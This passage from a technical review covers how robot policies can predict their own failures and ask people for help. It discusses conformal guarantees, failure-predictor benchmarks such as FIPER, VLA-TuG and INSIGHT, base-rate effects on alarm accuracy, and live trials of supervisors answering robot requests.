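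This holds for any sequence of events, even a hostile one, if the robot has a safe fallback, meaning that whenever $\lambda$ stays at or below $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ for $K$ decisions, the average loss over them is at most $\varepsilon$. If $\lambda$ starts 0.5 above $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ and $K = 1$, the bound is 20% after 60 decisions and 11% after 600.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, not any particular attempt. A robot could succeed 90 times in a familiar kitchen and then fail 10 times in a row in a new one without exceeding 10%. The robot also has to observe its losses, so it may break some cups before it becomes more cautious. Asking a person is a safe fallback only if the person can prevent the failure, which again depends on $q$.

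Lekeufack and colleagues don't guarantee that their method is useful either. A robot that asked for help at every step could meet the limit on failures without saving people any work. Similarly, in the Covid-19 study, a related adaptive method brought the error rate back to its target under severe shift, but its prediction sets were much less informative.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested their method in a simulation based on recorded pedestrian movements. At the three highest adjustment rates, it guided a robot through a crowd in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. At a lower rate, the robot adapted too slowly and hit someone. The formal bound holds at any positive rate, but a low rate makes the bound very loose over a short trip.

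Another difficulty is that a robot learning from human help finds out the right action only when a person supplies it. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) therefore update the threshold only when a person gives feedback, and give more weight to feedback that was unlikely to arrive. When the simulated expert began to prefer a different goal, the share of time under human control rose from about 20% to 60%, while it stayed near 30% with a method based on disagreement between several policies. The extra help let the robot learn the new goal faster.

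The new method outperformed the older one when the person wanted something different, but did about as well when a changed starting position put the robot in unfamiliar states. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies in the long run, whereas real deployments are finite.

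## Tests of failure predictors on recorded runs

Most evidence about failure predictors comes from recordings. Researchers let a policy attempt tasks without help and label each attempt as a success or a failure. They save the images, the planned actions and often the network's internal activations, then run the predictor on these recordings to see whether and when it would have raised an alarm.

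### What the scores measure

A predictor gives each step of a rollout a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A missed detection is a failed rollout without an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with at least one alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but causes more false alarms.

Researchers often summarise a predictor's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Some studies compare single steps instead of whole rollouts, which changes what the AUROC means.

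Lead time is the time between the alarm and the failure, so measuring it requires deciding when the failure happened. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, had Google's Gemini model mark when the decisive mistake first became apparent. If the robot was merely stuck, Gemini marked when an operator would take over. They count a detection as early only if the alarm comes at or before the marked moment. Many other studies accept any alarm before the rollout ends, even if the failure has already happened.

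Failed rollouts also tend to last longer, because a successful robot stops when it finishes. Römer, Kobras and colleagues found in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that a warning score accumulated over the whole rollout identifies failures mainly by their length. Such a score can look accurate in a test but still be useless as a warning.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

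Suppose 5% of rollouts fail, and a predictor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successes. Over 1,000 rollouts, we would expect the following.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot fails | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Robot succeeds | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of rollouts that fail, TPR the share of failures caught and FPR the false-alarm rate,

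$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 4.7% for half of the alarms to be right, and to about 0.5% for nine in ten to be right.

Test sets usually contain far more failures than a working robot should produce. In Podolinsky and colleagues' recordings, 58% of rollouts on the largest simulated benchmark failed, as did 64% of those on a real robot. If half of all rollouts failed, 90% of the alarms from the predictor in the example would be correct. The share of correct alarms in a test is therefore a poor guide to the share a supervisor would see.

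An alarm that is right a third of the time can still be worth answering. Under the ask-or-continue rule, with the earlier penalties of 20 for a failure and 2 for an interruption, answering is worthwhile if help lowers the risk of failure by more than 10 percentage points.

### Contradictory plans and unfamiliar features

Each new action chunk overlaps the unexecuted end of the previous one. If one chunk would take the arm to the left of a pan and the next would take it to the right, the policy may be failing. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) used this idea in an early monitor called Sentinel, which samples many chunks at each step, measures how much the old and new ones differ where they overlap, and adds up the differences.

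The tests of Sentinel's consistency check used small policies, each trained on a single task. In one simulation, two mobile arms had to close a box, and the policy succeeded in 41% of rollouts with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The check caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 7% of the successes. It caught only 44% of failures in tests where robots mostly stalled or steadily followed a wrong plan. Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to review video for such failures, and the two methods together caught 93%.

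On a real robot that pushed a chair, the combined monitor caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With so few failures, the true catch rate could be as low as about 72%.

FIPER, a method by Römer and colleagues, combines signals from the robot's observations and actions. The observation signal comes from two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful rollouts. Because the second network was not trained on unfamiliar observations, the two networks' outputs differ more on those.

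For the actions, FIPER samples many chunks, divides the range of positions into bins, and calculates the entropy, which is low when the samples fall into a few bins and high when they are spread across many. It uses entropy because a large spread doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. If half of the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, they differ a lot, but each one follows a clear option, and the entropy stays low because they fall into few bins.

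FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores stay high over a short period. In three simulated and two real tasks, Römer and colleagues compared this rule with raising an alarm on either score.

| Alarm if | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Sensitive | 92% | 65% |
| Both scores are high | Strict | 72% | 84% |
| Either score is high | Sensitive | 100% | 5% |
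| Either score is high | Strict | 98% | 18% |

Only the strict threshold has a conformal guarantee that limits false alarms in familiar conditions. If 5% of rollouts failed, only about 12% of alarms at the 92% setting would be correct. Ordinary work might produce fewer false alarms, because the test rollouts included deliberately altered objects and positions.

FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues, 2025) also learns from successes alone. It trains a model that can turn random noise into the internal features typical of successful rollouts. To score a new observation, it runs the process backwards and checks how far the resulting noise lies from the centre of the noise distribution. Römer and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, at 0.69, compared with 0.78 for FIPER. FAIL-Detect's results ranged from 0.92 for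 pushing a chair to 0.55 for pushing a T-shaped block.

These methods used single-task policies, and some sample dozens of chunks at every step, which is slow with a large model. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, designed a cheaper monitor for VLAs. It compares only the chunks that the policy produces anyway and divides the mismatch by the robot's speed, since a centimetre matters more in a slow, precise movement. It also measures how far the features just before the network's output lie from those in the fine-tuning data:

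$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu).$$

Here $f$ is the current feature vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features in the data. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features vary little.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either of its two scores is high, and adds only 1 millisecond to the 77 milliseconds π0.5 already takes. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on six real tasks, with about 80 rollouts per task for each policy. The two scores worked best on different tasks, and combining them usually ranked among the top three of the six methods compared. But in a long kitchen task with π0.5, the consistency score alone reached 0.99 on a combined measure of precision and catch rate, while the combination reached 0.74.

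Results also vary with the policy, so a predictor that does well on one may do poorly on another. On LIBERO-Plus, Sentinel's consistency check scored 1.00 on that measure with a VLA called X-VLA but 0.45 with π0.5. Part of the gap may come from how often each policy fails, which affects the measure.

### Novelty detectors mislead in both directions

In the box-closing task, Agia and colleagues also tested three novelty detectors, which compared current images with those from successful rollouts. All three raised an alarm in every failed rollout, but they also did so in every successful rollout with an unfamiliar box, so their alarms did not distinguish failure from success when the box was unfamiliar.

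With familiar boxes, the detector that used the policy's own image features caught only a quarter of the failures, while the other two detectors caught them all. There were few such failures, so the one-quarter figure is uncertain. But the problem is general, because a policy can generate inconsistent actions without any obvious visual anomaly, as Seligmann and colleagues note.

Römer and colleagues suggest testing whether a warning score is higher in familiar rollouts that fail than in unfamiliar ones that succeed. On average, FIPER's two scores passed this test with a wider gap than the alternatives, but scores varied widely across rollouts.

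Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL, even with its check on actions, can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the features and actions may both look normal. This gap is serious because VLAs in simulation often fetched the usual object regardless of the instruction.

### Watching progress and simulating outcomes

A vision-language model can detect some of these failures because it can take the task into account, but it needs video of the rollout. When Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single image in the box-closing task, it labeled every rollout a failure. With video, it detected 77% of failures and correctly labeled 91% of successes.

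It also took 14 seconds on average to answer. With unfamiliar boxes, its alarms came after 21 seconds on average, compared with about 15 for the consistency check. This is too slow to stop a cup from falling, but Agia and colleagues consider it acceptable for a robot that has stalled, where a few seconds make little difference.

A world model, which predicts what will happen after a given action, offers another possible signal. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with the images that follow, or simulate the planned movement and judge the outcome before the robot moves. Yuan and colleagues used simulated outcomes to choose between acting and asking. Seligmann and colleagues object that comparing predicted and real images requires another trained model, takes a lot of computation and is noisy. Simulating the movement first could give earlier warning than waiting for signs of trouble,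 but the world model, like the policy, learned from data and may be wrong in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Classifiers that learn from failures

Developers who have recordings of failures can train a classifier to recognise them. SAFE (Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains one on a VLA's internal features and labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the correct grasp is labelled a failure too.

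Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, try to avoid this without labels for individual steps. Their training rule requires the highest score in a failed rollout to exceed the highest score in a successful one. A second rule finds the point where a failed rollout's score rises most sharply and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. They report that the alarms came close to when people said the failure began. Their classifier was also 13.1% more accurate than a monitor based on a vision-language model, and more than 2,000 times as fast.

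Podolinsky and colleagues instead use the marked failure times. They train their classifier, VLA-TuG, on the steps up to each failure and leave out later ones, so that it doesn't merely learn to recognize the result, such as a dropped carrot. They tested it on tasks absent from its training and calibration data. Their main score is the share of failures caught early, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. An alarm that went off equally often in successful and failed rollouts would score at most 20%.

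| Held-out condition | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New simulated tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| New combinations of familiar parts | 67.0% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| A whole new skill | 67.8% | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| A new task on a real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

The SAFE column shows Podolinsky and colleagues' re-implementation of the version with a memory of earlier steps. SAFE's labels seem to account for much of its disadvantage on new skills. When Podolinsky and colleagues trained VLA-TuG's network with those labels, its score on new skills fell from 39.0% to 21.6%.

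On the real robot, neither classifier was much better than chance on new tasks. VLA-TuG did slightly better than SAFE on these tasks, but SAFE did better when the researchers moved the failure times one second later.

VLA-TuG treats every step before the failure, including the first, as a warning sign. It could therefore score well by recognising scenes in which the policy usually fails. Such a warning would be useful, but it wouldn't show a supervisor when the trouble was about to start.

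### Uncertainty in action tokens

Some VLAs generate movements as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates words. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every option, and these probabilities might reveal whether it is uncertain. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tested this on π0-FAST, a token-based relative of π0, by calculating four measures for every token.

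| Measure | When it is high |
|---|---|
| Entropy | The probability is spread over many tokens |
| Negative log-probability | The chosen token had a low probability |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | The evidence supports several tokens |
| Epistemic uncertainty | There is little evidence for any token |

The last two use the model's raw scores, from before it converts them into probabilities. If $\alpha_k$ is the evidence for the $k$th of the $K$ leading tokens, epistemic uncertainty is

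$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}.$$

Suppose two tokens are equally likely. The uncertainty is 0.5 if each has evidence of 1, and about 0.02 if each has evidence of 50. The entropy is the same in both cases because the probabilities are still 50% each.

A small transformer network takes the four measures for all the tokens in an action chunk as input and predicts whether the robot needs help. Karli and colleagues trained one version on step labels, which are an expert's judgments of whether each chunk contributed to progress. They trained the other only on episode labels, which record whether the whole rollout succeeded, and assumed that a failed rollout contains at least one step where the robot needed help and a successful one contains none.

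The researchers fine-tuned the policy for a toy kitchen and recorded 160 rollouts of four tasks, such as lifting a carrot, in familiar conditions. They recorded 469 more with changed positions and unfamiliar objects. Another 500 came from a second version of the policy, fine-tuned on LIBERO in simulation.

The network found many more of the individual steps that needed help when it was trained on step labels rather than episode labels. In familiar conditions, it found 78% of them with step labels and 19% with episode labels. In changed conditions, these shares fell to 43% and 10%.

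A supervisor may care more about whether a failed rollout triggers at least one request. The false-alarm rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the reported accuracies and the overall share of failures.

| Training labels | Conditions | Failed rollouts caught | Successful rollouts with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Familiar | 96% | about 41% |
| Step | Changed | 91% | about 52% |
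| Episode | Familiar | 73% | about 12% |
| Episode | Changed | 59% | about 19% |

In changed conditions, both versions missed more failures and raised more false alarms. Which version is better depends on whether missed failures or unnecessary interruptions are worse.

Karli and colleagues also measured how often each method would have triggered a request for help. They included a simpler method that sets a conformal threshold on average entropy and calibrates it with episode labels.

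| Method | First request in failed runs | Steps with a request, failed runs | Steps with a request, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels | Step 5.6 | 47.2% | 4.7% |
| Episode labels | Step 7.9 | 10.5% | 0.8% |
| Entropy threshold | Step 6.9 | 11.8% | 3.1% |

The version with step labels made requests about ten times as often in failed runs as in successful ones, but it still averaged 0.71 requests per successful run. If only 5% of runs failed, about two thirds of its requests would come in runs that were going to succeed.

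A single average of the token uncertainties was much less informative. Karli and colleagues found that the conformal thresholds were 46% to 50% accurate on individual steps in familiar conditions. Park and colleagues got similar results with OpenVLA, where four averages and maxima of token uncertainty had balanced accuracies of 0.49 to 0.53. The useful information seems to be in the pattern across tokens.

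Some of that pattern carried over from the real kitchen to the LIBERO simulation. A classifier trained with step labels on the 160 familiar kitchen rollouts caught 39% of failures in simulation, one trained on all 629 kitchen rollouts caught 72%, and one trained in the simulation caught 91%. More varied recordings evidently helped here, although adding the changed conditions did not consistently help in the kitchen tests.

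### When the camera or the task changes

A failure predictor is most useful in unfamiliar conditions, where its training data are least representative. In tests by Park and colleagues, several methods that worked moderately well on familiar tasks did little better than chance on new ones. The balanced accuracy of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.670 to 0.513, and that of FAIL-Detect fell from 0.658 to 0.545. A method that compares each step with its nearest neighbours in the data remained more accurate, although its score also fell, from 0.758 to 0.639.

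In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 100 rollouts in each condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations in one of the model's layers to recognise the last steps before a failure.

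The probe almost always scored a step from the 15-step window before a failure higher than a step from elsewhere in a failed rollout, with an AUROC of 0.972. A comparison method that measured how much the actions varied when the image changed slightly reached 0.496. The probe's result covers only steps within failed rollouts, so it does not show how accurately the probe could separate failed rollouts from successful ones.

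Training and testing also shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The probe's output may partly reflect scenes repeated from training, or how far the task had progressed. Mahato and Ren therefore describe the result as a separation found in hindsight, not a prediction on independent rollouts. The failure times came from automatic rules for drops, wrong objects and stalled progress, and nobody had checked them by hand.

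When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689. The starting positions were the same, so the AUROC might have been lower on new ones. When they changed the colours, they found no failures in 100 rollouts. This is odd, because the policy had failed in 43 of 100 rollouts with unchanged images, and it is a reason to be careful with the recorded outcomes.

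With unchanged images, the probe produced an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout. Many of the rollouts failed, so some of these warnings may have been correct, and the figure is not a false-alarm rate. But each rollout can fail only once, so there were more than three times as many warnings as possible failures. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from the same rollouts, so the count might differ on new ones.

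A low error rate per step can produce this many warnings. If a predictor had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 200 steps, it would interrupt 87% of successful rollouts. Real scores are correlated from one step to the next, which lowers this share, but a step-level AUROC does not show how many successful rollouts would be interrupted.

Even a weak predictor could be useful if its error rates were known and stayed the same on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues tested this with VLA-TuG. A statistical procedure uses 158 to 209 labelled rollouts to look for thresholds that meet, with 90% confidence, both a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught early. If it finds none, it does not certify the predictor. They ran the procedure on 14 different splits of the simulated data into familiar and new tasks.

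| False-alarm limit | Minimum caught early | Certified | False-alarm limit held on new tasks | Early-detection minimum held on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None possible | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
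| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Both bounds held in every certified case on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of certified cases. The paper's abstract gives a figure of at most 21% for earlier calibration methods, but in the full results the best earlier method met the limit in 50% of cases at the 10% target and 29% at the 15% target.

The comparison also favours VLA-TuG because the earlier methods had to provide a threshold in all 14 cases and VLA-TuG did not. At the 15% limit, VLA-TuG was certified and met the limit on new tasks in 6 of the 14 cases, or 43%. That is still better than 29%, but the difference is small for 14 cases, some of which shared new tasks. But refusing to certify is useful, because developers learn before deployment that the predictor can't meet their requirements.

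With a 20% false-alarm limit, the procedure could certify only that the predictor would catch at least 35% of failures early. Because a large share of the recorded rollouts failed, these rates imply that at least 71% of alarms are correct. If 5% of rollouts failed, the same rates would guarantee only that about 8% of alarms are correct.

### What recordings cannot show about help

A recorded rollout cannot show whether a person could have acted on the warning in time. In a test on recorded runs, an alarm two seconds before a cup tips over would count as an early detection, even if a person needs five seconds to take the controls.

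On Podolinsky and colleagues' real robot, failed grasps made up 57% of failures and happened 4.7 seconds into a run on average. Even an alarm at the start of the run would often leave a supervisor little time to respond, unless the robot paused.

The labels don't show whether a person's help would have been useful. Karli and colleagues label a robot as "needing help" at any step where its action makes no progress, whether or not a person could do better. A false alarm might also have led to a quick correction that saved time, even though the robot would eventually have succeeded by itself.

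When an alarm stops the robot, the recording no longer shows what would have happened without the alarm. Mahato and Ren therefore separated their main results from tests in which warnings ended the rollout. Podolinsky and colleagues let alarms trigger interventions in a few demonstrations. In one, the robot paused before dropping a bowl into the wrong compartment, a program moved the gripper towards the right one, and the policy then finished the task. The researchers did not measure how often such interventions worked or how often they spoiled a rollout that would otherwise have succeeded.

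In simulation, researchers could restore the exact state at each alarm and run it twice, once with the policy alone and once with a person in control. Comparing the failure rates over many alarms would give an estimate of how much the person's help reduces the risk of failure. But an operator who knows that every trial begins with an alarm is already paying attention, unlike someone who has been watching several robots for an hour and has just dismissed two false alarms.

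## Live trials in which robots ask and people answer

In a live trial, a person has to notice the robot's request, work out what is wrong and act. Most of these trials used small policies trained on a few tasks, or robots that explore instead of handling objects, so they provide only indirect evidence about robot foundation policies.

### A limit on interruptions

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) let a robot arm hand control to a person when its situation was novel or risky. The program measured novelty by how much the next action differed among several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data. It measured risk with another network, which estimated the chance of completing the task. Risk matters because a robot may need help even in familiar situations that require precision, such as fitting a ring over a peg.

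The supervisor chooses how often the robot may ask for help, for example at 1% of time steps. The program then sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed each one. Exceeding either threshold is enough to trigger a handover, so the total can be higher than 1%. In one test, novelty caused handovers at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

The robot takes control back only when its own choice of action is close to the person's and the risk is fairly low. This makes interventions longer but less frequent, which saves effort if switching takes time. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

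$$B = C\,(L + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of handovers in a rollout, $L$ the time lost in switching back and forth, and $I$ the length of an intervention. If switching takes 20 steps, four interventions of 5 steps cost 100 steps, while one of 20 steps costs 40.

Ten people then supervised three simulated arms that were each fitting rings over pegs. With three of the four methods, the robots asked for help, and participants played a card-matching game between requests. With the fourth, participants watched the robots constantly and decided when to step in.

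| Who or what triggers help | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger (predicted disagreement with the person) | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger (the same, with longer interventions) | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed more tasks than when participants only watched them. Watching three robots at once seems hard enough that a reasonably good alarm works better. Participants still controlled a robot for about 179 of the 350 time steps, so six such robots would have taken up all their time.

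### Learning when help is useful

The ask-or-continue rule requires estimates of whether the robot will fail alone and whether a person would do better. ThriftyDAgger estimates only the first. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues train a policy that estimates both. Their robots explore unfamiliar terrain and do not use VLAs. When a robot gets stuck, an operator helps by placing a waypoint on its map.

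The policy takes in a recent history of the robot's speed, movement, explored area and time since the last request, along with maps of nearby obstacles. Its network estimates the value of asking for help and of continuing, and the robot takes the option with the higher value. The network also predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after human help. Learning to make these predictions shapes the features that the decision depends on, though the robot does not use the predictions directly when it decides.

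Jiang and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded runs rather than new trial and error. They made more than 99,000 training sequences from 134 simulated episodes. The data came from *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), in which every operator watched the same recorded run until they intervened. A model of those operators supplied further interventions.

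In training, the robot gains a point at each step that explores new ground and loses a point at each step that does not. If a request leads to help and then to progress, the reward is

$$r = 1 + \frac{10}{1+e^{-\Delta A}},$$

where $\Delta A$ is the area explored after the help. Any progress makes $\Delta A$ positive, so the reward is between 6 and 11. Help without progress costs a point. An unanswered request also costs a point if the robot gets going by itself, but earns one if it stays stuck.

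The formula gives points for progress that follows help, whether or not the help caused it. A robot that was about to free itself would still earn at least 6 points. To measure the effect of help directly, Jiang and colleagues ran simulations from 40 random states, each with and without an intervention. Help increased the explored area by an average of 7.7 square metres (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). The helper in this test was a model of an operator, not a person.

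They compared the policy with three baselines:

- The threshold rule asks for help if the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds.
- The score rule asks if predicted progress alone is below 0.2 and the predicted usefulness of help is above 0.2, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
- LinUCB learns the expected reward of asking in each situation, but does not plan for later steps.

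Simulated novices and experts answered every request immediately.

| Method | Area, novices | Area, experts | Recovery time, novices | Recovery time, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 190 m² | 199 m² | 101 s | 71 s |
| Score rule | 205 m² | 219 m² | 64 s | 44 s |
| LinUCB | 206 m² | 224 m² | 57 s | 39 s |
| Learned policy | 217 m² | 232 m² | 41 s | 29 s |

The learned policy did best with both groups, but LinUCB achieved about 59% of the learned policy's gain in explored area over the threshold rule with novices and 77% with experts. Without its two extra predictions, of progress with and without help, the learned policy explored slightly less than LinUCB. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning from past interventions, and the rest from those predictions.

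In the live trial, 20 people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions. They also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected.

| | No requests | Threshold rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
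| Recovery time | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The difference in recovery time could be due to chance, and participants' trust in the robot did not differ clearly between conditions. But with the learned policy, the robot interrupted people less than with the threshold rule and still explored 14% more ground. Participants found requests most useful when they were busy with the photographs.

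The live trial did not include the score rule or LinUCB, so it does not show whether the more elaborate training was necessary. It also does not support the paper's claim that the policy preserves expert performance in real-time missions, because the results for experts come from simulation.

The method could carry over to VLAs. Developers could record what happens with and without help, then train the robot to ask when help would make a difference. The measured gains are less likely to carry over, because an exploring robot has a simple measure of progress and usually loses only time by waiting. A kitchen robot would need another measure, such as the estimated number of steps left in the task, and it may break something while it waits.

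### Failure predictors that call a person

In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) used a failure predictor on real robot arms to decide when to call a person. Their program simulates the next ten steps many times and calls if the results look unfamiliar or resemble the moments before earlier interventions. The person then watches and takes over only if necessary.

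After three rounds of deployment and retraining, the robot packed coffee pods successfully in 92.5% of attempts with this system and 57.5% with ThriftyDAgger. In gear assembly, the rates were 82.9% and 70%. The researchers kept the number of interventions similar, so better-timed interventions probably helped, but each system also trained its own policy on the data it collected.

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to a policy for ten real tasks, such as putting a mug on an oven tray. Its system, Sirius-Fleet, loosens the threshold for unfamiliar situations as the policy improves, so the robot asks less often.

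| Round | Success without help | Success with requested help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | – (a person watched throughout) |
| 2 | 52.5% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 71.5% | 96.3% |

In the third round, human help reduced the failure rate from 28.5% to 3.7%, preventing about 87% of failures, but it still took considerable work. Liu and colleagues report the success rate divided by $1 + H/T$, where $H/T$ appears to be the share of time steps with human involvement. Their results imply that this share was about 37% in the second round and 24% in the third. At 24%, one person could look after about four robots.

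The predictor's output did not always match people's judgments about when to intervene. In five simulated tasks, agreement ranged from 45% for turning off a tap to 99% for setting up a mug in a coffee machine. Liu and colleagues also note that they had only five operators and that the system suits slow tasks in which a person can easily correct a mistake.

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for several robots at once. Its predictor compares the rollout so far with every demonstration and raises an alarm if even the closest match is too different. The request for help joins a queue, and the next free operator takes it. If the robot has disturbed the scene, for example by spilling a cup of marbles, it retraces its movements while a person puts everything back.

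Over three rounds on four real tasks, ARMADA's success rate rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius, an earlier method in which a person watches constantly. The paper's abstract calls this a fourfold increase in success rate, but the factor of four compares the two methods' gains. The human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and 8.8 with Sirius, though ARMADA had needed more intervention at the start because of the retracing.

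In a mug-hanging task, ARMADA's predictor detected 78% of failures and raised false alarms in about 18% of successes. One false alarm came when the robot took a long time to grasp the mug but eventually succeeded. Other warnings came late because the early signs of failure were subtle.

Yu and colleagues also ran three towel-folding robots in parallel. Operators provided more than twice as much intervention data as they did with a single robot in the same time. The extra data is useful for training, but it also means the operators did more than twice as much work.

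Robots may be able to avoid some requests for help. *Recova* (2026) describes a robot that, after disturbing the scene, first tries a recovery skill it has already learned. An operator demonstrates the recovery only if no such skill applies or the attempt fails.

A VLA can also make it easier for people to help a robot. In *Assistron* (2026), participants rearranged objects with a VLA-controlled robot that did not know the intended layout. They gave verbal instructions, used a joystick when necessary, and spent half as much time actively controlling the robot as with the joystick alone. The participants decided when to step in, so the result does not show whether a VLA can request help at the right time.

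### What the helper needs to be told

A request is useful only if the person receiving it can understand it. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, tested this in a browser game with 240 participants. Some wrote requests on behalf of a robot, and others had to act on them without asking questions. Unlike "uninformed" helpers, "informed" helpers could see reference information, such as the functions of the control keys, the names of robot parts or the labels of rooms.

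The researchers showed 321 of the requests, with identical wording, to both informed and uninformed helpers. Informed helpers succeeded 76.9% of the time and uninformed helpers 60.1%. The people who wrote the requests knew that some helpers might lack the information.

The gap was largest when helpers had to connect two robot parts with invented names such as "Vornak".

| How the request identified the parts | Informed helpers | Uninformed helpers |
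|---|---|---|
| Names only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible features | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible features only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

The table does not prove that describing colours and shapes caused the improvement, because the writers chose their own wording. But an uninformed helper had no way to find out which part was the Vornak. In the object-fetching task, helpers could learn the room names by walking around, and the gap was small enough to be due to chance. A request should therefore include what the helper cannot easily discover.

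Ekpo and colleagues also had three language models write requests. In 560 trials with 70 people, informed helpers succeeded 73.9% of the time and uninformed helpers 57.5%, a gap almost the same as with human writers. The models wrote the same requests for both groups. A deployed robot might do better if it could distinguish trained operators from passers-by.

Uninformed helpers also reported a higher workload (47.4 out of 100, compared with 37.7), and people who found a request clearer tended to report a lower one. So an unclear request can make help less effective and more tiring to give. The game allowed no follow-up questions and involved no physical robot, so the gap might be smaller in a real conversation.

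### The supervisor's time and attention

A person who takes over from a robot has work to do before and after moving it. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the steps for a remote driver. After a notification, the driver assesses the situation, steers the vehicle past the difficulty, brings it to a safe state, hands back control and keeps watching until the connection ends.

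In 20 trials reported in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), it took 3 to 10 seconds to gain manual control of a bolting robot after stopping it. Someone busy with another task would probably take longer. Unless the robot pauses, these delays are often too long to prevent early failures such as the failed grasps that Podolinsky and colleagues recorded.

Pausing can be risky for a humanoid, which needs power to stay upright. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains that even returning to a neutral standing position can be dangerous if the floor is slippery, people are close by or the robot is holding something. Researchers there worked with Siemens on a monitor that warns an operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely. A humanoid would have to ask for help while it could still stop safely.

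Even an attentive supervisor may make things worse by intervening. *Q-OIL* had eight people watch simulated robots and intervene when progress seemed too slow. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, according to a reference estimate of how well each action would turn out.

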